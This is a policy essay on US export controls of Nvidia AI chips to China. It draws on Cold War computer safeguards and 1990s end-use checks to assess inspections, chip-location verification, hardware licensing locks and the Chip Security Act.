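The history of the H20 closely follows the security dilemma that Kot describes, in which each side's precautions alarm the other. American officials feared that the Chinese army would use Nvidia's chips, so they restricted the chips. Chinese buyers turned to smugglers, and members of Congress proposed tracking the chips. The CAC treated the proposal as evidence of a threat, and the Chinese government pushed companies towards Huawei. An American who already distrusted China could see this attempt to escape American pressure as preparation for a conflict.

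The pattern continued in November 2026, when China made threats in response to the remote access rule, which was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls. Three days after the announcement, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They were warm in public but left the dispute over AI chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

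Fear may not explain the whole dispute. If it did, reassurance should help, but when Washington relaxed its rules on the H20 and then the H200, Beijing limited purchases of them. Perhaps the reassurance was too weak, since Congress was discussing chip tracking at the same time. But China was subsidising its chipmakers before the controls began, and it might have protected them from Nvidia however friendly the United States had been. Some of the conflict is ordinary industrial rivalry, which better communication would not remove.

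### Military-civil fusion and the Chinese answer

The American reply is that China brought the distrust on itself. China had both military-civil fusion and the National Intelligence Law in place by 2017, five years before the chip controls. On this view, the controls have to cover civilian buyers because China has made its civilian and military sectors hard to tell apart.

Chinese officials have long answered that other countries, above all the United States, also use civilian technology for defence. There is some historical support for their position, since military-civil fusion was partly a precaution against the United States, based on lessons Chinese leaders drew from the Gulf War.

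The analysts in ThePrint's column also accuse the United States of a double standard for acting against Huawei on security grounds while exporting hardware it could use for its own surveillance. This is the strongest part of China's case. Washington kept Huawei out of American telephone networks because Chinese law could force the company to help spies, without waiting for public proof that it had done so. American law can also compel companies to help intelligence agencies, so the same reasoning justifies China in excluding Nvidia.

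The comparison supports China's refusal to buy American chips much more strongly than it supports China's demand that the United States sell them. Both governments can be prudent to refuse each other's equipment, but the American worry about military-civil fusion concerns who uses the chips after they reach China. In their statements on the 2026 rules, neither China's foreign ministry nor its commerce ministry offered American officials a way to check that chips sold to a civilian company had stayed with it.

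## Whether outsiders can check who uses the chips and for what

From 1971 the Soviet Union bought large computers from Western companies on condition that the companies' own staff could come in and check what the machines were doing. China has not offered this kind of inspection. In the 1990s the United States tried to check computers it had already sold to China, and in the first year it verified one of 191.

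### Western computers in the Soviet Union

*Safeguarding Détente*, by the historian Mario Daniels, recounts the Soviet case (DAAD (2024)). Until 1971 the United States and its allies embargoed computer sales to the Soviet bloc. Then the British company ICL tried to sell two machines to a physics institute at Serpukhov, which had the world's largest proton accelerator. American officials vetoed the sale because they feared that the Soviets would use the machines for nuclear weapons calculations. The British prime minister, Edward Heath, protested, and President Nixon allowed the sale on condition that the buyer accept "safeguards". In 1974 Henry Kissinger made this the general policy for large computers.

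The safeguards varied from sale to sale. For the biggest machines, the seller's staff had to visit every month and report to their own government, and sometimes engineers stayed on site for years. The computers recorded their calculations, and the records went to the local US embassy for American intelligence analysts to study. If a machine looked too powerful for its stated purpose, officials could make the seller slow it down. They also limited the stock of spare parts, because computers of that period broke down often.

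Moscow agreed to all this without much argument, although it kept international nuclear inspectors out of its territory until 1986. Daniels attributes the agreement to Moscow's need for computers. Around 1970, the United States had about 63,000 computers in use and the Soviet Union had at most 6,000.

The sellers paid for the safeguards and complained about the cost. ICL spent between £60,000 and £80,000 a year at Serpukhov. A German official estimated that five years of monthly visits would cost about 5 per cent of the price of a typical large system. If Nvidia spent the same share on a sale of 10,000 H200s at the reported price of $27,000 each, it would have $13.5 million for inspections, enough to pay for a resident team for five years. Cost is therefore probably not the main obstacle today.

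### A travel agency's computers

The most revealing case was IBM's proposal to sell a pair of linked computers to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency. Robert Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defence, sent the commerce secretary a task force's report on how to safeguard the computers (*Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*, 1975).

Under the task force's plan, Intourist would report each month how each computer's time was divided among 13 categories, including scheduled work, maintenance and idle time. IBM software would produce the figures, and an IBM employee would have to be present and sign them. IBM staff would stay for at least three years, and longer if Intourist's own work did not yet fill at least 75 per cent of the machines' time. If American officials thought more than a quarter of the time was poorly explained, they could ask for details of the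 programs.

The task force thought this would give "some chance" of detecting a substantial diversion of the second computer, which produced routine reports and served as a backup for the first. An outside observer would have had very little chance of detecting it. The task force also considered disabling the computers' floating-point arithmetic, which weapons designers need but a booking system does not. IBM could have done this for about $50,000, but Soviet engineers could have reversed it with a small wiring change.

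The task force concluded that no safeguard could prevent the KGB from using the computer to track foreign tourists alongside Intourist's normal business. The KGB already received a daily list of these tourists, and a central record of their hotels and trains would have made them much easier to follow. It could have looked up a guest's hotel the same way a booking clerk would, without moving the computer or running a secret program on it.

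The same problem arises with AI. If a Chinese company runs a model for paying customers, a police force can be one of them. All the chips would then be in the right building, doing the work the company had declared.

The US government rejected the Intourist system in September 1975 and licensed a smaller one a year later. The task force had warned that safeguards only make diversion less likely, so the chance that some diversion goes unnoticed grows with every installation that relies on them.

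### How small a diversion matters

An American expert panel judged that the Soviets would not bother to divert the computers at Serpukhov unless they could take at least about 25 per cent of the capacity for two years or more. The panel thought foreign specialists at the institute would probably notice a diversion of that size.

American officials were much less relaxed when Control Data, an American computer maker, applied in 1975 to sell its Cyber 76 computer to the Soviet weather service. The machine was more than 16 times as powerful as the IBM computer they had approved for a Soviet truck factory. Control Data offered to keep two employees in Moscow, give them the only copy of the operating system's code, and monitor the machine from a terminal in the United States. A panel of 26 government experts still found no workable safeguards. Its members worried that the Soviets could split a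 secret calculation into runs of a tenth of a second, each too short to detect.

Control Data replied that getting even ten hours a month from such runs would take 12,000 of them a day, which would be visible in the records. It also said that nuclear weapons work for the US government took the equivalent of 450 hours on a Cyber 76. At ten hours a month, that would take almost four years. Control Data seems to have had the stronger argument, but relations with Moscow were getting worse and the government refused the licence in 1977.

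In 1976, a Pentagon advisory panel under Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, objected that the companies that reported violations also wanted to sell more computers, which gave them a reason to overlook what they saw.

According to Daniels, there is no known case of the Soviets breaking a safeguard agreement. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because monitors could have missed a violation and some uses were undetectable. The Soviets also had other ways to get computing power. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes a semiconductor smuggling ring in 1977–1980 and the diversion of VAX computers in 1983, and says both directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design. A buyer that can use smuggled machines for weapons work has little reason to misuse the inspected ones.

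These agreements were also unusual for the Cold War. As the National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994) explains, the wider Western controls assumed that Soviet agencies would try to divert technology, and hardly relied on Soviet cooperation.

### Supercomputers for China in the 1990s

In the 1970s the US government decided to treat China like the Soviet Union for computer exports and to study safeguards further, according to a document released by the CIA. Two decades later, it mostly left exporters to judge whether their Chinese customers were civilian.

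GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the system that began in 1996. Officials measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. For China and 49 other countries of concern, an exporter needed a licence to sell a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a military user, or above 7,000 to a civilian one. Between the two limits, it could ship without a licence if it decided that the buyer was civilian. (One H200 is thousands of times faster than the higher limit.)

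In 1997 it emerged that several computers had gone without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China. Congress then required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any machine between the two limits. The defence, energy and state departments and the arms control agency could also review each notice, and if any agency objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. In just over a year the agencies objected to 101 of 938 proposed sales. Most of the resulting applications went back to the exporters without a decision, which blocked the sales.

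Many of the objections concerned Chinese telecommunications companies, which American arms control officials believed had close ties to the army. Four of the proposed sales were to Chinese users who had previously received computers without a licence. This suggests government reviewers knew things about the customers that the exporters didn't know or chose to ignore. Some exporters responded to the new procedure by substituting a computer just below 2,000 MTOPS, much as Nvidia later designed chips to fit under the limits for China.

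Congress told the Commerce Department to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it arrived. Officials called these visits post-shipment verifications, now usually called end-use checks. China refused to allow any for machines shipped before June 1998, saying the visits infringed its sovereignty.

In June 1998 the Commerce Department and China's trade ministry reached an arrangement that was not legally binding. Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, testimony to a Senate committee on behalf of the audit office, set out how little it gave the Americans:

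- China could refuse any request, and chose the date if it agreed.
- A Chinese ministry would carry out the check, and American diplomats could attend only by invitation.
- No check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

A data centre may use an AI chip for five years. Under the 1998 terms, the army could have waited half a year and then used the chip for the remaining four and a half years without any risk of a visit.

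### What the checks found

The first year of checks covered computers exported between November 1997 and November 1998.

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China accounted for 190 of the 286 computers that nobody had checked. Of those 190 computers, 105 had shipped before the June arrangement. Another 82 had shipped afterwards but without a Chinese end-user certificate, which China required before it would consider a visit. American rules did not make exporters obtain one until February 1999. Requests to visit the other three computers were still pending.

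All 104 completed checks were favourable. Another check, still unfinished, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. GAO lists that check among the countries outside China, so the possible diversion was found in a place where American officials could go and look. The lack of diversions found in China is almost no evidence that none occurred, since only one machine had been checked there.

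A favourable check also gave only limited assurance. Officials noted the computer's serial number, asked who had remote access, and looked for signs of military ownership or security that seemed too strict for a commercial site. Johnson told the Senate that the visits were important for detecting and deterring the physical removal of computers but "do not verify computer end use". Energy Department officials had told the auditors that it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing. Experts could find out more from its internal data, but this would be costly and intrusive.

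The limits soon went out of date. American engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter, now the F-35, on computers rated at 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. By May 2000 a military user in China could buy a computer in that range without a licence. The US government had raised the limits because it thought such computers were too widely available to control.

### Inside an AI data centre

Suppose a Chinese company has a data centre with 10,000 licensed H200s, about as many as ByteDance and Tencent each received in August. An American inspector wants to know whether the Chinese army is using any of the chips. She could count them, read the electricity meter, ask for a list of customers and examine the logs.

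Counting chips works quite well if an inspector can choose which ones to see. If a company had moved 500 of its 10,000 chips to a military site, an inspector who picked 60 serial numbers at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of choosing at least one missing chip. If it had moved only ten, she would have to check about 2,600 for the same chance. She would also need to arrive at short notice, or the company could bring the chips back for the day. Even a perfect count would only show where the chips were, and the army could still be using them over a network.

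The electricity meter would help reveal only a very large discrepancy. The site should draw about 14 megawatts at full load, so a reading of 7 might mean that half the chips were gone or just idle. Removing one eight-chip server would change the total by less than 0.1 per cent, and a warm afternoon could change it by more. If the army's work replaced a customer's, the reading might not change at all.

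A customer list gives an investigator names to check, but China controls the bank and company records that might expose a shell company. The army could also spread its work over many accounts. Participants in a working group described by Tang and Tran thought that if a user could split a job between about ten clusters, the threshold for reporting large jobs might have to be ten times lower. Investigators would then need to compare payments and the timing of jobs across accounts, including those of many ordinary customers.

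Logs are more useful because they can record which programs ran, for how long and on how many chips. But the company could edit them before handing them over. The Intourist plan dealt with this by having IBM's software produce the records while an IBM employee watched. The equivalent now would be Nvidia employees working inside Alibaba's data centres, which is hard to imagine after the Chinese regulator's accusations over the H20.

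She could not copy everything the chips did either. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one snapshot of all 10,000 would take up about 1.4 million gigabytes, and a snapshot every minute would produce about 2 billion gigabytes a day. If she took a few snapshots at random instead, she would probably catch a job that ran for weeks but could easily miss one that lasted a few seconds.

If a company cooperated fully, an inspector could also test its account of how it had trained a model. The company would give her the training program, the data and copies of the model saved during training. She could then rerun a short stretch of the training on other chips and check whether she got nearly the same weights. This could expose a false account, but the company would have to hand over its most valuable secrets, and the method would be little help in checking the short jobs that customers send to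 a finished model.

Even accurate logs would not show what a job was for. A customer that uses a model to transcribe recorded telephone calls could be a call centre checking its service or a contractor working for the police. To find out which, an inspector would have to investigate the customer outside the data centre, which she could not do in China without the government's help.

### What American officials can check in 2026

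The H200 licences rely on the buyer's own security plan, customer checks and list of remote users. IAPS considers these requirements sound but says BIS has "almost zero leverage" to enforce them after export. It also repeats a description of BIS enforcement as running on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel". IAPS doubts BIS would notice a buyer sending a model's weights across a Chinese network. BIS would have to monitor the buyer's digital activity closely, which the policy gives it no legal power to do.

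IAPS goes further in its brief on H200 exports, calling it "nearly impossible" to verify users and uses in China. That is fair about uses but too pessimistic about where large numbers of chips are, which visitors could check if China let them in.

BIS can request visits in China, but it depends on the Chinese commerce ministry to arrange them. The two governments replaced the 1998 arrangement with a new understanding in 2004, and an American export control officer in Beijing has made visits under it with Chinese officials. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a public list of buyers it cannot verify. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List. This gives Chinese companies a reason to want the visit, but it does not solve the problem of what a visitor can learn.

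Officials have much more power before the chips leave, but it is not clear that they have used it well. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company with an empty office, to assemble H200 servers. New Matrix has ties to Wise Road, a company on an American blacklist. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the investigation found empty offices, unknown addresses and links to sanctioned military suppliers at two approved buyers.

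An empty office does not prove that the army was the real customer, and a company that assembles servers may do the work elsewhere. But anybody who visited the address could have seen that the office was empty, without going near a data centre. Haste may explain the oversight. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

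EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records, released by a House committee, of licences that BIS granted to Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026. The licences cover more than 879,000 chips, almost as many as the cap, which IAPS estimated at 890,000. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so BIS may still have time to reconsider some of the buyers.

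Outside China, the November 2026 rule puts more of the checking on companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires overseas data centres and chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. These companies lose business when they find something wrong, as Bucy pointed out about computer sellers in 1976.

### What imperfect checks can deter

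Inspections can still be useful if they catch only large diversions. If the army took a quarter of the chips in the 10,000-chip data centre, it could train the 100-billion-parameter model from the first section in about ten weeks. With 100 chips, or 1 per cent of the total, training would take nearly five years, but the army could run about 50 copies of a finished model at once. Inspectors who could reliably notice a 25 per cent diversion would therefore make secret training difficult but do little to prevent the use of existing models.

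This protection is more useful if the army needs to train its own models on secret data than if it is satisfied with models that Chinese companies train openly for their customers, because a large job that runs for weeks leaves more signs in the logs and power use.

Repeated visits also help. If each visit had an independent one in ten chance of exposing a particular diversion, monthly visits for three years would expose it with a probability of about 98 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because a company that had found a good hiding place could use it every time. But a long series of visits would still worry a cheat much more than the single visit China might have allowed in 1998.

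Investigators can sometimes find diverted chips without site visits. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found such cases in six months of government records and trade data. It counted only chips named in the documents, so it thinks the true number is almost certainly higher. It still wants proper checks on users after the sale. Buyers who learn that investigators read these records can also leave out the chips' names.

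The checks have to be backed by a threat to stop deliveries, which is harder to make effective for AI chips than it was under the Soviet safeguards. A mainframe could stop working if it lacked one part, and the Intourist plan would have limited the spares on site to four months' supply. A company with 10,000 identical chips can shut down a few broken servers and use them for parts. It would lose capacity slowly and might keep most of the site running for years after Nvidia cut it off.

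The timing of the agreement probably mattered even more. Soviet buyers accepted inspections in the sales contract, before they had the computers. Washington got only a weak arrangement with China, in June 1998, after American companies had already shipped 105 computers there. Most of the approved H200s apparently have not been delivered, so the United States could make regular visits a condition of shipping the rest. But China would have to want the chips enough to agree, and so far Beijing has been holding back H200s that it could have without inspections.

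## Whether a chip can be located, limited or switched off from abroad

An American inspector needs China's permission to enter a data centre in Shanghai, but functions built into the chips could report or limit where or how they are used without anyone entering. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed several of these functions, known as hardware-enabled mechanisms, which would be part of the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip). Some need only new software on chips that Nvidia already sells. Most of those that could stop a chip from working would need a new chip design and years of development.

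### The case for building control into the chip

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that AI chips are a convenient place to put controls. A few companies design and make these chips, which accounted for fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2023. A government could therefore demand special features in them without affecting phones or cars.

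They also think such features could make export controls less sweeping. If American officials could tell that chips sold to Malaysia had stayed there, they would have less reason to restrict sales to the country. CAIS Action Fund, which wants Congress to require location checks, also argues in its lobbying paper *The Chip Security Act* that without them Washington has to choose between blocking sales to countries where smugglers operate and letting the smuggling go on.

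This argument is about third countries. It is harder to make for a rival state, and O'Gara and colleagues accept that a government might need extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before relaxing its controls.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the factory stored in it and sends the result back. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and measures how long the exchange took.

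Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km.

A round trip of 4 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 400 km of the server. It will usually be much closer, because cables bend and equipment takes time to respond. If processing took 1 of the 4 milliseconds and the cable was 1.5 times as long as the straight-line distance, the chip would be 200 km away.

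Timing a chip's replies to a server can prove that the chip is nearby, but not that it is far away. One would expect a round trip of 40 milliseconds from a chip 4,000 km away, but a chip in the next building could take as long if its network were congested. The method therefore lets an honest owner show that a chip is where it should be, but it cannot find a missing one.

Timing replies to several servers can narrow down a chip's location. If two servers 600 km apart each get a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 400 km of both, which limits it to an area about 200 km wide and 530 km long.

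The closer the data centre is to China, the faster the reply must be. The table gives the round-trip time below which a server in each city could rule out that the chip is in China. The distances are approximate and measured in a straight line.

| Server in | Nearest Chinese province | Distance | Reply must arrive within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | Yunnan | 830 km | 8.3 milliseconds |
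| Hanoi | Guangxi | 140 km | 1.4 milliseconds |

Singapore is an easy case, since a local reply should take far less than 20 milliseconds. Hanoi is difficult because delays in ordinary network equipment could use up much of the 1.4 milliseconds.

The CAIS Action Fund puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. By the formula above, the round trip could take no more than 0.8 milliseconds for the first distance and 0.32 milliseconds for the second, so the server would have to be in or near the same city as the chip.

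Either figure is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell Alibaba's data centre from an army laboratory across town. The check also would not reveal an army user who reached the chips over a network. Location verification can help against smuggling through third countries, but it does almost nothing to stop a licensed buyer in China from letting the army use its chips, which is the problem the H200 sales raise.

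Chip-tracking technology exists at least in prototype. The CAIS Action Fund says developers have made it work on Nvidia's H100. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the requirement, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

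Location checks that are feasible on a cooperative customer's chips may not be reliable worldwide. A stolen chip sends no reply, but neither does one that is broken, in storage or behind a closed firewall. Suppose that a system covers 100,000 chips and 1 per cent of them are offline for innocent reasons on any given day. If smugglers took 200 more, the number of chips not replying would rise from 1,000 to 1,200, which might look like normal variation. Over several weeks, most of the original 1,000 would start replying again and the stolen 200 would not. Somebody would then have to visit the site, which American officials can usually arrange in Singapore but usually cannot in China.

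### Proving which chip it is and what it is running

The signature in the location check depends on attestation, a way to verify a chip's identity and the software it runs. When the chip starts up, a security circuit computes a short digital fingerprint of its firmware and settings and signs it with the chip's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key from the manufacturer can confirm which chip it is, that it is genuine, and that it is running firmware the manufacturer approved.

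Attestation already works on commercial products. Nvidia sells it as a security feature to customers who want to be sure nobody has interfered with the machines processing their confidential data, and large cloud companies use it.

Attesting to the chip's workload, the job it is doing, is much harder. A fingerprint of the program would show whether a laboratory was running the code it had declared, but civilian and military laboratories can train models with identical code, which would have the same fingerprint. O'Gara and colleagues describe more ambitious schemes, in which the hardware would report how much computation a training run had used, on what data and by which technique, without revealing the model. They treat these as open research questions.

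*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into four grades, from ready to deploy to speculative. The top grade includes cloud companies' billing records and, if the data centre cooperates, software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. One such program was right 95 per cent of the time across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to mislead it. It also cannot tell military AI training from civilian, only AI training from other heavy computing.

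Officials would learn more from a meter that counted a chip's operations. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but engineers added them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to falsify the figures. A tamper-resistant meter still needs research and development. With one, an auditor could add up the totals for a data centre and compare them with what its owner had declared. An unexplained 6 × 10²⁴ operations would be enough to have trained the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the first section, but the auditor would still have to find out what they were used for.

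### Limits on networking

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in constant communication, so a government might let a buyer have many chips but prevent it from joining them into one large cluster. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the links between chips. Each chip would exchange data only with chips that held the right keys, and the manufacturer or a regulator would issue keys for groups of a fixed maximum size.

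Suppose the limit was eight chips per group. Eight H200s could run several copies of the 100-billion-parameter model for paying customers, but would need about 59 years to train that model. The limit would therefore allow most commercial use while blocking the largest training runs, unless developers could train efficiently across many separate groups. Ansari lists progress in that kind of distributed training among the main threats to any policy based on compute.

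Nvidia has sold a much cruder version of this limit. The H800, its modified H100 for China, had links between chips that ran at less than half the H100's speed. The limit was permanent, needed no keys, and applied to speed rather than the number of chips. DeepSeek wrote its software to suit the slower links and still trained a leading model. A cap on group size would be a tighter restriction, but it remains a proposal, and engineers would have to make it work with the many ways companies connect their chips.

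Even a perfect cap would leave small military jobs untouched, because an army could run a finished model on one group of eight.

### Licences that expire

The strongest proposal, which O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, is a chip that works only while it has a valid licence. The chip would leave the factory with a meter and an initial allowance of, say, 10²¹ operations, enough to keep an H200 busy for about a month. Each calculation would reduce the allowance. Before it ran out, the owner would ask for a renewal, and the licensor (the manufacturer or a government) would send a signed message specifying that chip and a new allowance. The chip would check the signature before continuing. Without a renewal, it would stop or slow down.

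A host state can block an ordinary kill switch by cutting the data centre's connection to the outside world, because the switch depends on a command reaching the chip. With an expiring licence, the licensor only has to stop sending renewals. The owner can carry a renewal into the building on a memory stick, so the system would also work in data centres kept offline for good security reasons.

The shutdown would be gradual. If Washington issued 90-day licences on staggered dates and then refused all renewals, half the chips would stop within about 45 days and the rest within 90. Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner but cause more accidental shutdowns. If renewals succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, about ten chips in a 10,000-chip cluster would stop in each round of renewals, and each failure could interrupt a training run that used the whole cluster.

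An expiring licence would also not make military use of the chips any easier to detect, though it would make the punishment heavier. American officials would still need evidence that the army was using a company's chips before they could refuse that company a renewal.

Ansari compares several designs for the meter and the lock. One, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which can disable essential circuits if it does not receive a valid licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. But the blocks are exposed, with no single protective barrier around them.

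In another design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), Petrie and colleagues put a second processor next to the AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure. All instructions and data would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could count operations or enforce other rules. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but a single failure would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the design would slow the chip down. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the security core. That could make the system more acceptable to a foreign buyer, because the buyer's engineers could read the plans, though they would still have to check that the factory had followed the plans.

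None of this is close to production. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A company that started in January 2027 would reach that point between mid-2032 and early 2035. A few governments could insist on the features because chip manufacturing is now concentrated, but Ansari warns that this concentration may not last that long.

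### What chips already in China can be made to do

An H200 in a Chinese data centre can prove its identity and report its firmware. It could probably take part in a location check if its owner installed the necessary software and allowed the messages to leave the data centre. All of this depends on the owner's consent. Nvidia can make that software a condition of repairs and updates, but the owner can keep running the chip with its existing software.

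There is no public evidence that anyone outside China can switch that chip off. Nvidia denies having a kill switch, and its customers' engineers have not reported finding one. A software update cannot add a tamper-resistant meter or a licence lock to a finished chip, because those mechanisms need circuits that the chip does not have. The more powerful proposals therefore cannot be applied to the about 4.6 million AI chips that CSIS expected China to have at the end of 2025, and they could never have been applied to the Chinese-made ones.

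New features spread only as fast as owners replace their chips. A company that replaced a fifth of its chips every year, and bought only models with the new feature, would have it in 40 per cent of its chips after two years and in all of them after five. Nvidia has stopped shipping licensed American chips to China, so Chinese companies are not replacing their chips with these at close to that rate. For now, a new feature on American chips would reach the mainland mostly in smuggled chips.

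Before the roughly 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong left the United States, Washington could have required location software on them. Now it would have to ask their Chinese owners to install it.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centres. On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, it made the free tool compulsory for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly buy AI chips and rent them out.

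Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It uses signal delay and server data to assess whether chips are in their authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). For comparison, smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024 alone, by the middle estimate.

Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement and did not explain whether customers must install the tool on equipment they already own, according to *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. The report cautions against thinking of the tool as a built-in GPS tracker or a remote shutdown system. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites.

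The requirement covers customers like Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that buys thousands of chips to rent out. It does not apply to American cloud companies' data centres abroad, and it does not clearly apply to a company such as ByteDance that buys chips mainly for its own use. It also does not help with chips that have already disappeared, because the tool can only report on machines that run it.

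Nvidia can enforce the rule by refusing future business. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. A company in Malaysia that needs each new generation of chips to compete should have good reason to comply, but a buyer in Shanghai that cannot get the new chips anyway would have little.

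The announcement weakens the industry's argument that tracking may not be feasible. A company that requires customers to verify their chips' locations evidently believes that verification works well enough to be useful, at least with customers who want to stay on good terms with the company.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks, which are currently Nvidia's policy. Congress has changed the bill a great deal since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and much of the disagreement about it arises because people quote different versions.

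The *Chip Security Act* (Cotton, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 (bill summary, *HR-3447-119*). In June 2026 its sponsor, the Republican Bill Huizenga, proposed another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

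| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A "chip security mechanism" within one year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require them |
| Study of further mechanisms | Due within one year | Due within two years, then yearly for three |
| If Commerce finds one appropriate | It must require it | It may require it |
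| Ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | Part of the study | Not mentioned |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Commerce has no duty to require them |

In the June version, a "chip security mechanism" can be a periodic audit of the data centre, a statement from a reliable company that it still has all its chips, a location check by signal delay, or something else that the commerce secretary accepts. The mechanism does not have to be in the chip, which answers the objection that some data centres have no outside connection. A law often described as chip tracking could therefore lead to more site visits and no new technology. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post on the similar text that the House committee passed in March, objects that the audits are only "periodic". Without a requirement for surprise visits, a company could prepare for each one.

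The amendment also does not direct officials to require location checks that need physical changes to the chip. It exempts chips in the United States and lets the commerce secretary waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much.

Supporters and critics of the act disagree most about kill switches. Under the June wording, nothing in the section may be "construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The commerce secretary therefore has no duty to require a kill switch, but the wording does not prohibit Nvidia from building one, so the CAIS Action Fund goes too far in writing that the act "explicitly forbids" them. Nor does it clearly prohibit the secretary from choosing to require one, because the exclusion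 covers what the law directs, and the power to add further mechanisms after the study is optional. A court might well read the exclusion more broadly, since it would otherwise have rather little effect, although the drafters could have written "may not require" instead.

The critics have a better case against the original bill than against the later one. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that the 2025 Senate bill ordered a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Those methods would naturally include disabling the chips, and Commerce would have had to require whatever it found appropriate, so the bill could have led to a kill switch. Huizenga's amendment drops that phrase and a reference to checking workloads, but it keeps a general instruction to examine "any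 other method" that the secretary thinks suitable for preventing unauthorised use.

Neither version requires or bans a kill switch, but the June version makes one much less likely. The same exclusion also seems to cover expiring licences and limits on networking, because both hinder what a chip can do. Of the mechanisms researchers have proposed, the amendment therefore pushes the government only towards locating chips and confirming their identity.

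The requirement would change very little for chips lawfully in China. The required mechanism has to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", which includes China, and a licensed H200 is already there. On paper the requirement also applies when a chip changes hands within a foreign country, but a Chinese company that secretly passed its chips to the army would be very unlikely to install tracking software first.

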